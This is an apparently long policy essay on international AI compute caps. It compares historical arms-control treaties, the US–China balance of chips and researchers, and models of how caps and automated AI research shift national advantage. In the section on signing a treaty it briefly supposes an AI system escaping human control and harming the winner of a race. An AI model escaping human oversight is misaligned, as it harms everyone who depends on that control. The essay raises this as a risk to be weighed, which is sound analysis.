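Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was cheating but couldn't prove it. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but the same tanks can grow germs for a vaccine or a weapon. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Biopreparat hid the scale of its programme for about fifteen years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989.

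The Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons since the 1920s, so the convention didn't start this work. The program turned to genetic engineering because American scientists learned to splice genes in the early 1970s, just as the diplomats were finishing the convention, and leading Soviet biologists persuaded their government that the new methods had military uses. The convention probably mainly changed how the Soviet Union organized the work, which now needed a civilian disguise.

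Fear of American cheating helped keep the Soviet programme going. The United States had ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed it continued in secret. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991.

It is hard to say what the Soviet Union gained. It had weapons no rival could match, but it never used them in a war, and a weapon nobody knows about can't deter anyone. Its lead lasted as long as it did partly because the United States had stopped developing such weapons. Under a compute cap that allows research, rivals would keep looking for the same algorithms and often find them. If a treaty also restricted research and most states obeyed, a state that cheated could stay ahead for much longer.

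### What carries over to algorithms

States were already developing torpedoes, multiple warheads and biological weapons before the treaties that supposedly encouraged them. The treaties affected how much states invested in this work and how carefully they hid it. Only the heavy cruisers and large carriers owed their form mainly to a treaty. AI companies already work hard on algorithmic efficiency, so a compute cap would probably lead them to do more of this research and publish less of it.

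The weapons also became visible at some point. A battleship spent years in a shipyard, and satellites or radar could detect a test flight with multiple warheads. Once a missile was in its silo, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads it carried, so a ban on multiple warheads was practical only until one side had finished testing. A new training method never becomes visible, because a training run looks the same from outside whichever method it uses.

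Huntington expected qualitative races to keep rivals roughly equal, partly because new weapons take so long to produce. While one side builds up its stock, news leaks and the other side starts its own programme. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and a hydrogen weapon only ten months after. Algorithms don't have to be manufactured, so a team that finds a better method can use it in its next training run, and rivals may get no warning.

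However, rivals can copy an algorithm much faster than a weapon. In 1940 an informant told the American naval attaché in Tokyo about the Type 93. According to *H-008-3* (Cox 2017), the US Navy's weapons experts dismissed the report because they thought that Japan couldn't have built a better torpedo than theirs and that compressed oxygen was too dangerous. Even if they had believed it, the navy would have needed years to design and manufacture its own. An AI developer that hears about a new training method can often test it within days on a few chips. Leads in algorithms should therefore be shorter than leads in weapons, if the method leaks at all.

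Guesswork would probably play a larger part in a race over algorithms, because intelligence services would have much less evidence about a rival's algorithms than about its ships or troops. Huntington thought states could run an arms race only if they knew roughly what the other side had, and they made large errors even about forces they could count. In 1909 Britain ordered four extra battleships because it wrongly suspected Germany of building more than it had announced. In 1914 the German and French armies each believed that the other was larger by more than 100,000 men.

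Algorithms also improve faster than naval technology did. The Washington treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider changes that new technology might require. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a commonly used estimate, effective compute under a fixed cap would grow more than 6,500-fold in that time. A cap that tightens as algorithms improve also gives states a reason to hide their progress, which the naval treaties did not. Japan hid the Type 93 to surprise its enemies, and it would have kept its full tonnage if they had found out.

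## Which states gain when research counts for more than chips

According to the argument's fifth premise, a compute cap helps states with many able researchers and hurts states with many chips. Japan's torpedoes suggest that ingenuity can partly make up for a shortage. Whether a cap would help and hurt states in this way depends on which states have the researchers, which have the chips, and how many of those chips the treaty lets them keep using.

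### Where the chips are

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the country had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its dataset in March 2025, and China had 15 per cent. Other countries shared the remaining tenth, including Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be important in supercomputing. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), gives nearly the same American share for May 2025.

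More recent estimates put the United States further ahead. In *America and China*, an essay published in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency in November 2026, Dan Wang writes that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at about nine.

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of a single site in Inner Mongolia. They used the type, size and number of its cooling units to estimate how much power the computers inside could draw, and Huawei's sales to infer which chips were installed. They concluded that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 910B chips, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90 per cent confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000).

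Horinger is probably one of the three or so largest AI data centres in China, yet SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times its capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its directory of data centres, projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. All the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 would equal about 690,000 H100s, well short of Colossus 2 alone.

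The gap in manufacturing is wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the same ratio for 2026 and projects that Huawei's output will fall to 2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2027, even on generous assumptions.

| Comparison | Date | American lead over China | Source |
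|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI supercomputers, by location | March 2025 | 5 to 1 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| National computing capacity | November 2026 | 7 to 1 | Freedom Frequency |
| National computing capacity | October 2026 | 9 to 1 | Parrack |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | November 2026 | 14 to 1 | Cottier and Bye |
| Output of Nvidia and Huawei | 2026 | 25 to 1 | Somala and Bye |

Comparing chip production exaggerates the gap because Chinese companies also buy and rent foreign chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post story, reports that China's remote access to foreign clouds is equivalent to about a million H100s this year and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A million H100s is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger.

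Rented chips would complicate any cap on a state's total hardware. Inspectors count chips by location, so a limit on the chips inside each country would allow Chinese companies to keep renting them in a third country. A limit on the chips each country's companies use would cover rentals, but cloud providers would then have to identify their customers reliably.

American policy also contributes to China's shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. A president can change export policy quickly, but training experienced researchers takes years.

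The two countries differ as much in spending as in hardware. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest a little over $53 billion over three years. Brookings argues that Chinese policymakers and companies are more interested in efficient models and in applying AI. If so, China has already begun to compete in the way expected under a cap, and a cap would hurt it less than the United States.

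### Where the researchers are

Nobody has a comparable register of talent. Scher's estimates of the number of relevant researchers vary widely depending on the definition. Counting researchers who publish papers used to be a reasonable substitute, but leading companies now publish less, so the count misses many of the people who would matter most in a secret race. It also favours China, the largest publisher of AI research, even though American companies have better models.

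Wang puts the American lead in models at six to nine months and credits researchers drawn by money and chips with maintaining it. American companies earn far more revenue than Chinese ones, which pays for high salaries. Many Chinese researchers move to the United States for that pay, for talented colleagues, and for much more compute than they would have at home.

A country's supply of researchers depends partly on its supply of chips, though the premise treats the two as separate. If a treaty gave the United States and China the same number of chips, an American company could no longer offer a recruit from Beijing more computing power than a Chinese company could. It might also lose some of the revenue that pays for its salaries. The United States would then gradually lose researchers as well as its lead in chips. A cap that applied only to training runs would preserve most of what attracts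 these recruits.

The movement of researchers has already slowed, according to Stanford HAI's figures on arrivals in the United States, and China now requires important AI staff to get permission to travel. Both changes make today's distribution of talent more likely to last.

A researcher's nationality, employer and place of work may also be tied to different countries. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing introduced residual networks, whose shortcut connections almost every large model now uses. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is in California. Three researchers at the University of Toronto built the neural network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. They trained it on two gaming chips, and Google bought their company the following year. Canada and Britain have long produced researchers who mostly ended up using American chips.

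### How the kind of cap changes the result

A simple example shows how much depends on what the treaty limits. State X has 100 units of compute, and its algorithmic efficiency doubles every year. State Y has 10 units but better researchers, and its efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year. They start with equally good methods, and each state's largest training run is in proportion to its compute. After t years, Y's effective compute as a fraction of X's is

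(10 × 2.5^t) / (100 × 2^t) = 0.1 × 1.25^t

Without a cap, Y catches up after about ten years. Few governments could count on staying ahead in research for that long.

Under a treaty that limits each state to 10 units of compute in total, Y overtakes X immediately and leads by a factor of 1.95 after three years. If the treaty instead limits only the size of a single training run, X keeps the rest of its chips and can use them for experiments. If those experiments raise X's efficiency growth from twofold to threefold a year, X leads by a factor of 1.7 after three years, even though both states train their best models with the same compute.

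| Rule | X's yearly gain in efficiency | X's effective compute after three years | Y's effective compute after three years | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2-fold | 800 | 156 | X, 5.1-fold |
| 10 units of compute per state | 2-fold | 80 | 156 | Y, 1.95-fold |
| 10 units per training run | 3-fold | 270 | 156 | X, 1.7-fold |

The last row depends on whether extra experiments could speed up X's research that much. Parrack suggests that a company with 3.5 times the compute of a rival may do research about 1.9 times as fast. If so, research speed is roughly proportional to the square root of compute, and X needs about 1.7 times its previous experimental compute to keep pace with Y and about 2.5 times to reach a threefold yearly gain.

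Y would stay ahead even if X moved the chips it no longer needs for large training runs to experiments. If X had divided its compute as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024, with 90 per cent going to experiments, stopping its final training runs would give it only 11 per cent more compute for experiments. X's efficiency would then grow about 2.1-fold a year.

X has two better options. It could take chips away from its commercial services, or it could run smaller experiments. If no legal model can use more than 10 units, a full-scale test needs a tenth of the compute it did before, so the same chips can run ten times as many. X could therefore achieve a threefold yearly gain if its researchers can think of enough useful things to test.

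The same square-root rule makes the cap on total compute look much worse for X. The example assumes that X's efficiency keeps doubling even after X gives up nine-tenths of its chips. By Parrack's ratio, X's research would slow to less than a third of its former speed, and its efficiency would grow only about 1.24-fold a year. Y would then lead more than eightfold after three years. Parrack's figure is a rough estimate for a much smaller difference in compute, so the exact result is unreliable. But it suggests that a cap on total chips would hurt compute-rich states in both training and research.

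A cap on research compute would have nearly the same effect on the race for better algorithms, but X could use its remaining chips to serve customers or its armed forces. Parrack considers this a good position for the United States. Suppose the United States has nine times China's compute, and each country spends the equivalent of half of China's compute on research. The United States then has 17 times as much left to run finished models. Even if Chinese models were somewhat better, American companies and agencies could run many more copies. The argument about a hidden race is mostly about each side's best model, so it leaves out this advantage.

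### Which states resemble X and Y

The United States has plenty of both chips and talent, so a shift in importance from compute to talent wouldn't simply favor China. A cap could remove much of the American lead without putting China ahead.

A rough calculation supports this. If the compute used in leading training runs grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold. Wang's lead of six to nine months then means four to eight times as much effective compute. Parrack thinks a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one. If both use the same share of it for training, chips account for most of the gap, and American methods are only about 1.1 to 2.2 times as efficient as Chinese ones.

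That range is too uncertain to show which country has the better methods. If the ratio is seven, which is Wang's figure for the two countries as a whole, the same calculation makes Chinese methods anywhere from slightly worse than American ones to nearly twice as good. Distillation also makes Chinese methods look better than they are, since some of the Chinese models' capability may come from American models. If China's methods are slightly behind but improving faster, China resembles Y. If American methods are improving at least as fast, equal caps would leave the United States with a small lead.

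The Gulf states are in a weaker position. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy describe energy and capital as the Gulf's main offerings, and both are most valuable when AI companies want ever larger data centres. The United Arab Emirates has tried to develop its own talent and has opened a university devoted to AI, but hiring enough people to compete with California or Beijing would take many years. A cap on total chips would greatly reduce the value of Gulf energy and capital, while a cap on training runs would reduce it less because Gulf data centres could still run finished models for foreign customers.

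Britain, Canada and France are the clearest examples of talent-rich states with few chips. None of them could now match the largest American training runs, but under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, any of them could afford hundreds of full-scale tests. A strict cap might therefore create more competitors, as well as helping China against the United States. Germany, Japan, Israel and South Korea could also become competitors for the same reason. Each new programme would give the others one more rival whose algorithms they couldn't see.

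These governments would first have to secure the talent. Many of the best researchers in London work for Google DeepMind, and their methods belong to an American company. A British programme would have to hire the researchers away, pay Google for its methods, or take the methods by law. France has an independent developer in Mistral, which gives it a better starting point than the size of its data centres suggests.

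American compute belongs mostly to companies. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, companies' share of AI computing capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The American government would need the companies' cooperation to turn spare chips into a national research programme, and competing companies might duplicate one another's experiments. A state with fewer chips could make up for some of the shortfall by running a single programme well.

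### AI systems as researchers

So far, no state has been able to quickly expand its research workforce by spending more. This is changing as AI systems learn to do research, because a state can run more of these systems by adding chips.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, studies how much its own researchers gain from agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

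Success rates varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring a training run saves a researcher's time but doesn't produce a new method. OpenAI's figures are therefore stronger evidence that agents can take over much of the routine work of research than that they can replace the people who have the ideas.

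That help requires a lot of computing power. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers consume up to $23,000 of it a day. Over 250 working days that would come to almost $6 million, probably more than most of them earn. A company or state with few chips couldn't give many researchers that much help. But OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

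The amount of work that agents do is a poor measure of how much they speed up research. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) discusses an earlier figure, which OpenAI calculated by adding up its agents' running time and dividing the total into eight-hour days. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds a full workday to that total, so the figure doesn't mean that OpenAI's research had become three times as fast.

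There is less evidence on judgement, but it also suggests that AI is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of AI research decisions made by its model, Claude, and by human researchers. Models released in 2025 did better than the people half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. If this trend continues, a talent-rich state could lose its advantage in choosing what to work on as well as in carrying it out.

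### Whether the process can sustain itself

The strongest case for chips would be a loop in which AI systems find better algorithms, which produce better AI systems, and so on. Cunningham and colleagues ask when such a loop would make AI progress accelerate without more people or chips. Their basic model holds training compute constant, so it describes a developer under a training-run cap fairly well.

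The loop has three links, and progress accelerates if the product of their strengths is greater than one:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

The researchers estimate the return to research by comparing growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in the effort that goes into it. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of one. To measure capability, the researchers use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They find that efficiency has to grow about 2.7-fold to raise the index by 6.5 points. That makes the third link 6.5, so the middle one must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means the loop sustains itself if each additional point raises research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

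To see how close AI companies are to that threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09.

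The true figure was probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, and faster engineering doesn't speed up every part of research. In a survey by METR, which evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Spread over 16 points, those gains would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. But the value of each additional point is rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, but didn't give the share itself.

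A loop below the threshold still increases a lead. At 9 per cent against a threshold of 15, its strength is about 0.6. Suppose a state permanently doubles its research effort. Without the loop, the model implies that its methods eventually become twice as efficient as they would have been. With the loop, the better methods add effort of their own, which leads to more improvement, and so on:

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5

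The long-run gain is therefore 2^2.5, or more than fivefold. If the survey's upper figure of about 4 per cent per point is right, the gain is closer to 2.6-fold. These estimates extend the calibration of Cunningham and colleagues, who didn't compare states.

The loop strengthens any lead in research effort, whether from people or chips. A talent-rich state would also benefit, as long as its researchers were still doing work that AI systems couldn't. At the loop strengths estimated so far, automated research increases the advantages states already have, but doesn't yet let a compute-rich state pull far ahead of all the others.

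### How far chips regain the advantage

Better algorithms also make each automated researcher more capable, so a state with fewer chips can compensate with better models. Cunningham and colleagues describe the amount of AI labour available for research as

AI labour = K × C^γ

where K is the compute that runs the AI researchers, C is their capability and γ measures how much quality counts compared with quantity. They take C to be the exponential of the capabilities index. Older estimates then imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3, which makes each point on the index as useful as 16 to 35 per cent more chips.

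If X can run ten times as many AI researchers as Y, and both train their models at the same legal limit, Y needs methods about 3 to 11 times as efficient as X's to match X's AI labour. If efficiency triples every year, Y needs a lead of roughly one to two years. A well-guarded government programme might keep its methods secret that long, but a company selling its models probably couldn't. The less secret the research is, the more automation favours the side with more chips, because once everyone's models are about equally good, the side running more copies does more research.

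Many copies of a good AI researcher may still make limited progress. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can quickly check the result, as when an agent rewrites code to run faster. It may help less with new network designs, which take more compute to test. If training has two necessary parts that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one, training can become at most twice as efficient, even if the improved part ends up needing no compute. Better code can likewise at most double the speed of a chip that already achieves half of its rated speed.

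X's automated researchers might therefore produce a burst of improvements and then run out of easy ones. Y's human researchers could then become important again, if they were better at finding the new designs. The need to run experiments could also slow X down, although under a training-run cap X would have more chips for them than Y would.

The kind of cap matters even more once AI systems do most of the research. Under a training-run cap, X can use its spare chips both to run AI researchers and to test their ideas. By Parrack's ratio, ten times the chips would make its research more than three times as fast. If Y's efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year, X's would grow about 3.7-fold, and Y's talented people would make little difference. Full automation would therefore largely reverse the fifth premise for the caps that most drafters propose.

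A cap that gave both states the same number of chips would prevent this, because they could run the same number of AI researchers. Human talent would also matter less, since both states could replace most of it. Their starting points would then matter more than chips or human talent. Cunningham and colleagues warn that accelerating progress could turn relatively small differences in technical skill into large differences in power. The state with the better AI researchers when the cap took effect would improve them faster, even with the same hardware. That state would have been the United States in November 2026, according to Wang's estimate of the lead in models.

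## Which states would sign a cap that tightens

A compute cap changes who leads in AI only if governments accept it. A government that expects to lose by a treaty can refuse to sign, but the alternative is an unrestricted race. It must therefore compare its prospects under the treaty with where it would probably end up in that race, which may be quite different from where it stands today. It must also consider how dangerous the race is, since an AI system that escaped human control would harm the winner too.

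### The signing condition

A state should sign if

(risk of catastrophe in a race − risk under the treaty) × cost of catastrophe > loss of relative position

A state that expects the treaty to improve its position has a negative loss, so it should sign even if it thinks the race is perfectly safe.

Suppose a government values being ahead at 100 and being level at 60, and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000. Losing its lead under a treaty would leave it 40 worse off, so signing is worthwhile if the treaty lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than four percentage points. If the government expects the risk to fall from 10 per cent to 3, the reduction is worth 70 and it signs. A second government that assigns the same values but expects the risk to fall only from 2 per cent to 1 would refuse, because that reduction is worth only 10.

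A cap that tightens should protect for longer than a fixed one. A treaty that also restricts research tends to protect most, but it takes away the advantage of states that are strong in research.

All this assumes that the other signatories comply. As Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

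### Four types of state, three treaties

The table compares each state's position under a treaty with its position in an unrestricted race. It assumes one limit on training runs for everybody, and it leaves out the value of greater safety.

| Type of state | Fixed cap | Tightening cap | Tightening cap with research restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich in both (United States) | Loses part of its lead in compute | Loses more of that lead | Also loses future gains from research, but keeps any lead in methods it already has |
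| Talent-rich only (Britain, Canada, France) | Gains | Gains more, up to a point | Loses most of the gain |
| Compute-rich only (the Gulf states) | Loses | Loses more | Loses less than under a tightening cap alone |
| Neither (most other states) | Little change | Little change | Little change, but has to pay for monitoring |

China is harder to classify. It has far more chips than Britain or France but far fewer than the United States, so in negotiations with the United States it would often reason like a talent-rich state.

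Tightening the cap helps a talent-rich state only until the cap reaches the largest training run that state can afford. Suppose it can afford 10 units of compute, a richer rival can afford 100, and their methods are equally good. Under a cap of 50, the rival can use five times as much compute. Under a cap of 20 it can use twice as much, and under a cap of 10 the two are level. Further cuts limit both equally, but they also help states that can afford only 5 units catch up. A talent-rich state should therefore want the cap to fall to its own limit and no further, unless it wants more cuts for safety.

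If two states have equal compute and equally good methods when research stops, they stay level. Research restrictions therefore remove the one advantage of a state with many researchers but little compute. A state with plenty of compute but few researchers benefits from them, because the cap doesn't need to fall as fast when algorithms improve slowly. The Gulf states might therefore support research restrictions that Britain and France oppose. This could change if AI systems do research, since a state with many chips would then have research of its own to protect.

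A state that is rich in both should leave research unrestricted if it expects to win a race in algorithms, much as the United States left multiple warheads out of SALT I. If it expects to lose that race, restrictions would preserve the advantage its current methods give it.

States would also find a tightening cap harder to assess than a fixed one, because they would be agreeing to later cuts whose size nobody yet knows. A compute-rich state might fear that an expert panel will lower the cap faster than algorithms improve.

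A state could resist research restrictions in the negotiations and still sign a treaty that includes them. Britain might well prefer a tightening cap that leaves research free. But if the United States and China will agree only to a treaty with restrictions, Britain's alternative is a race in which it is far behind. It loses little by signing, and even a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe could justify that loss.

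Fear can also persuade the leading states to sign, but only if they share it. If only one is afraid, the other can hold out for better terms. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that a deal to pace AI needs mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust, and a danger that both sides believed in would create that self-interest.

### The American position

President Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 September 2026, the day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for one. He said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". A government that values the lead so highly and thinks catastrophe so unlikely would find almost no cap worth signing.

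Trump also suggested that winning would help deal with the risks. If he is right, a treaty that helped China catch up would make the world more dangerous, and the left-hand side of the signing condition could be negative. Amodei shares part of this view. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that he called a Chinese lead a "grave danger", although he wants everyone to slow down.

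Congress is less united. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, wanted some guardrails but said that losing the lead over China would threaten national security. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, wanted to slow development down. Democrats won the midterm elections in November, which could produce stricter domestic rules. But the president negotiates treaties, so a compute cap is unlikely while Trump holds his view.

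In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misread China's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. America's lead in chips supports Vagle's argument, but it eases worries about a voluntary slowdown more than worries about a binding cap, because a cap would make much of that lead less useful.

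In late November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing the lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

### The Chinese position

On 14 September, China's foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei by saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one's interest (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, interpret this as a rejection of slowing down.

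Guo's actual words were narrower. In Xinhua's Chinese text, a reporter asked about the calls for a slowdown and about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Guo objected to people spreading "threat narratives", which addresses the second point. He didn't say whether China would accept limits that applied equally to both countries.

Amodei's essay had given China reason to be suspicious. Castillo and Chan report that he wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but also said that global pacing would need China's cooperation. A Chinese official could easily conclude that China was supposed to slow down and stay behind. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that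 safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

President Xi had proposed an open-source AI community the day before Guo spoke, which was quite a different offer. He made it at a summit in New Delhi of the BRICS group of emerging economies, which includes Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. Raj (2026), in *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push*, reports that the community would include cooperation on large language models and specialised training programmes. The Chinese news site Caixin describes it as an open-source "zone" that China would take the lead in building.

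Offering open models suits a country with strong developers and a shortage of chips, because the models can win partners without using up chips at home. A training-run cap, fixed or tightening, would leave room for this policy, but research restrictions might not. The MIRI Technical Governance Team explains that its draft agreement would make it illegal to publish, teach or fund banned research anywhere. Chinese developers could then no longer openly share their most useful discoveries with BRICS partners. However, Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs*, points out that Beijing was already considering limits on its own models, so it might not insist on openness.

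Chinese leaders have also shown signs of concern about safety. Castillo and Chan report that the head of China's Ministry of State Security wanted to speed up work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. On 19 November Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Leicht and Singer think China's position may well change if its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also doubts that global cooperation will come before a major incident.

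So far the two governments have agreed only on measures that require neither side to give up its position. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they agreed at their September summit in Washington to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. In November, according to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither measure limits compute, and a state could accept both while intending to race as fast as it can.

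### A deal that leaves China second

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will refuse any pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", or slowing China's AI development, so that China prefers a mutual deal. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, had called collaboration the rational response to Chinese advances. They still want a deal, but now think the United States needs to apply pressure to get one.

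How far their objection applies depends on the treaty. A deal would preserve the American lead if both countries slowed down in proportion, or if China slowed down while American chip controls continued. An equal cap on training runs wouldn't preserve it permanently, because China could overtake the United States with better algorithms. The freedom to improve algorithms may therefore be part of what makes a cap acceptable to China, although treaty drafters usually regard it as a loophole.

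Research restrictions would close that route. If American methods were better when the treaty took effect, China would be stuck behind, and the objection would apply in full. If Chinese methods were about as good, the two countries' largest legal models would be roughly equal, but the United States could still run many more copies of its own. China might reasonably see that as second place too and ask for limits on total chips.

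The threat of throttling works by making the race look worse to China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how large the American lead in compute could become under two policies. In one, the United States takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American compute under supervision. In the other, it strictly enforces controls on rented compute and smuggling, and stops licensing H200 chip sales to China.

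| American policy | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional approach | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The threat of strict controls is powerful if China struggles to make chips, because the controls would then more than triple the American lead. If China succeeds, they would increase the lead only from three to five. Chinese leaders who trust their own chip industry would therefore worry less about the threat. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while China tries to build its own chips, which suggests the government is already willing to accept some of the harm from strict controls.

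An American lead of 17 to 1 gives China a strong reason to sign a cap, but the American government would also give up much more by signing than it would with a lead of 3 to 1. Pressure on China brings a deal closer only if American leaders are prepared to trade the lead for safety. Rhodium Group describes a different position among supporters of strict controls, who think the United States can slow down only if China does so at the same time.

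The United States began tightening its chip controls before there was any deal to trade them for. Days before the November meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to American chips in overseas data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new curbs will test the US-China détente. The controls can persuade China to sign a cap only if China believes that signing would end them. Otherwise they mostly confirm the suspicion that safety is an excuse for containment. Hsiao's *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (2026) reports that even the executive who proposed pacing admits a verifiable limit between the two countries may be unachievable.

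### Middle powers

India has tried to avoid choosing a side. It used its AI summit in Delhi to propose a path between Washington and Beijing, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026). Chinese analysts interviewed for Deng's *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (2026) see shared interests between the two countries in open-source technology and applications, but think cooperation will need greater political trust.

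India has many engineers and few advanced chips. A cap would narrow the gap between its best models and those of the two leaders. India would benefit more if it could also use foreign models and chips to build services, so it would presumably want the treaty to guarantee that access. Research restrictions would be less attractive, because they could stop India from building up its own research just as a lower cap made that work affordable.

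Britain, Canada and France have similar interests but more researchers who already work at the frontier. They gain the most in relative terms from a cap that leaves research unrestricted, but they can't bring one about because the United States and China have most of the chips, and a treaty without either of them would limit very little. Middle powers have more influence over the details, particularly if they supply something the treaty depends on, as the Netherlands does with ASML's chipmaking machines.

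Small states with neither chips nor talent would give up almost nothing by signing, but the MIRI Technical Governance Team expects them to hesitate over the cost of monitoring, which is large compared with their economies. Early members bear most of that cost because there are more outsiders to watch and fewer states to share the work. The team wants rich countries to help pay, and would offer members the use of shared computing clusters for socially beneficial AI.

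### States that stay outside

A state outside the treaty could keep improving algorithms without restriction. The MIRI team thinks this progress could, in the extreme case, cancel out the members' advantage in compute. But it thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to get that far, mainly because members would control most of the world's chip supply. The team wants members to deny outsiders advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to check that nobody outside is using members' chips remotely. The chips outsiders already own would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

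The team doesn't calculate how many years it would take, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a dangerous system would need 10²⁸ FLOP with the methods available when the treaty begins. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed performs about 10²² FLOP in a year, so an outsider with a thousand of them could use about 10²⁵ FLOP for training in a year. To build the system with that much compute, it would need methods a thousand times as efficient.

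| Outsider's H100s | Years needed if efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | Threefold a year | Tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 | 8.4 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 6.3 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 4.2 | 2 |

"Many years" fits the two slower rates, but not the fastest. The last column also greatly understates how long an outsider working alone would take, because these rates come from research by the whole field, using enormous amounts of compute. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Parrack's rough estimate implied, a state with a hundredth of the field's experimental compute would work at a tenth of the speed and take 63 years instead of 6.3.

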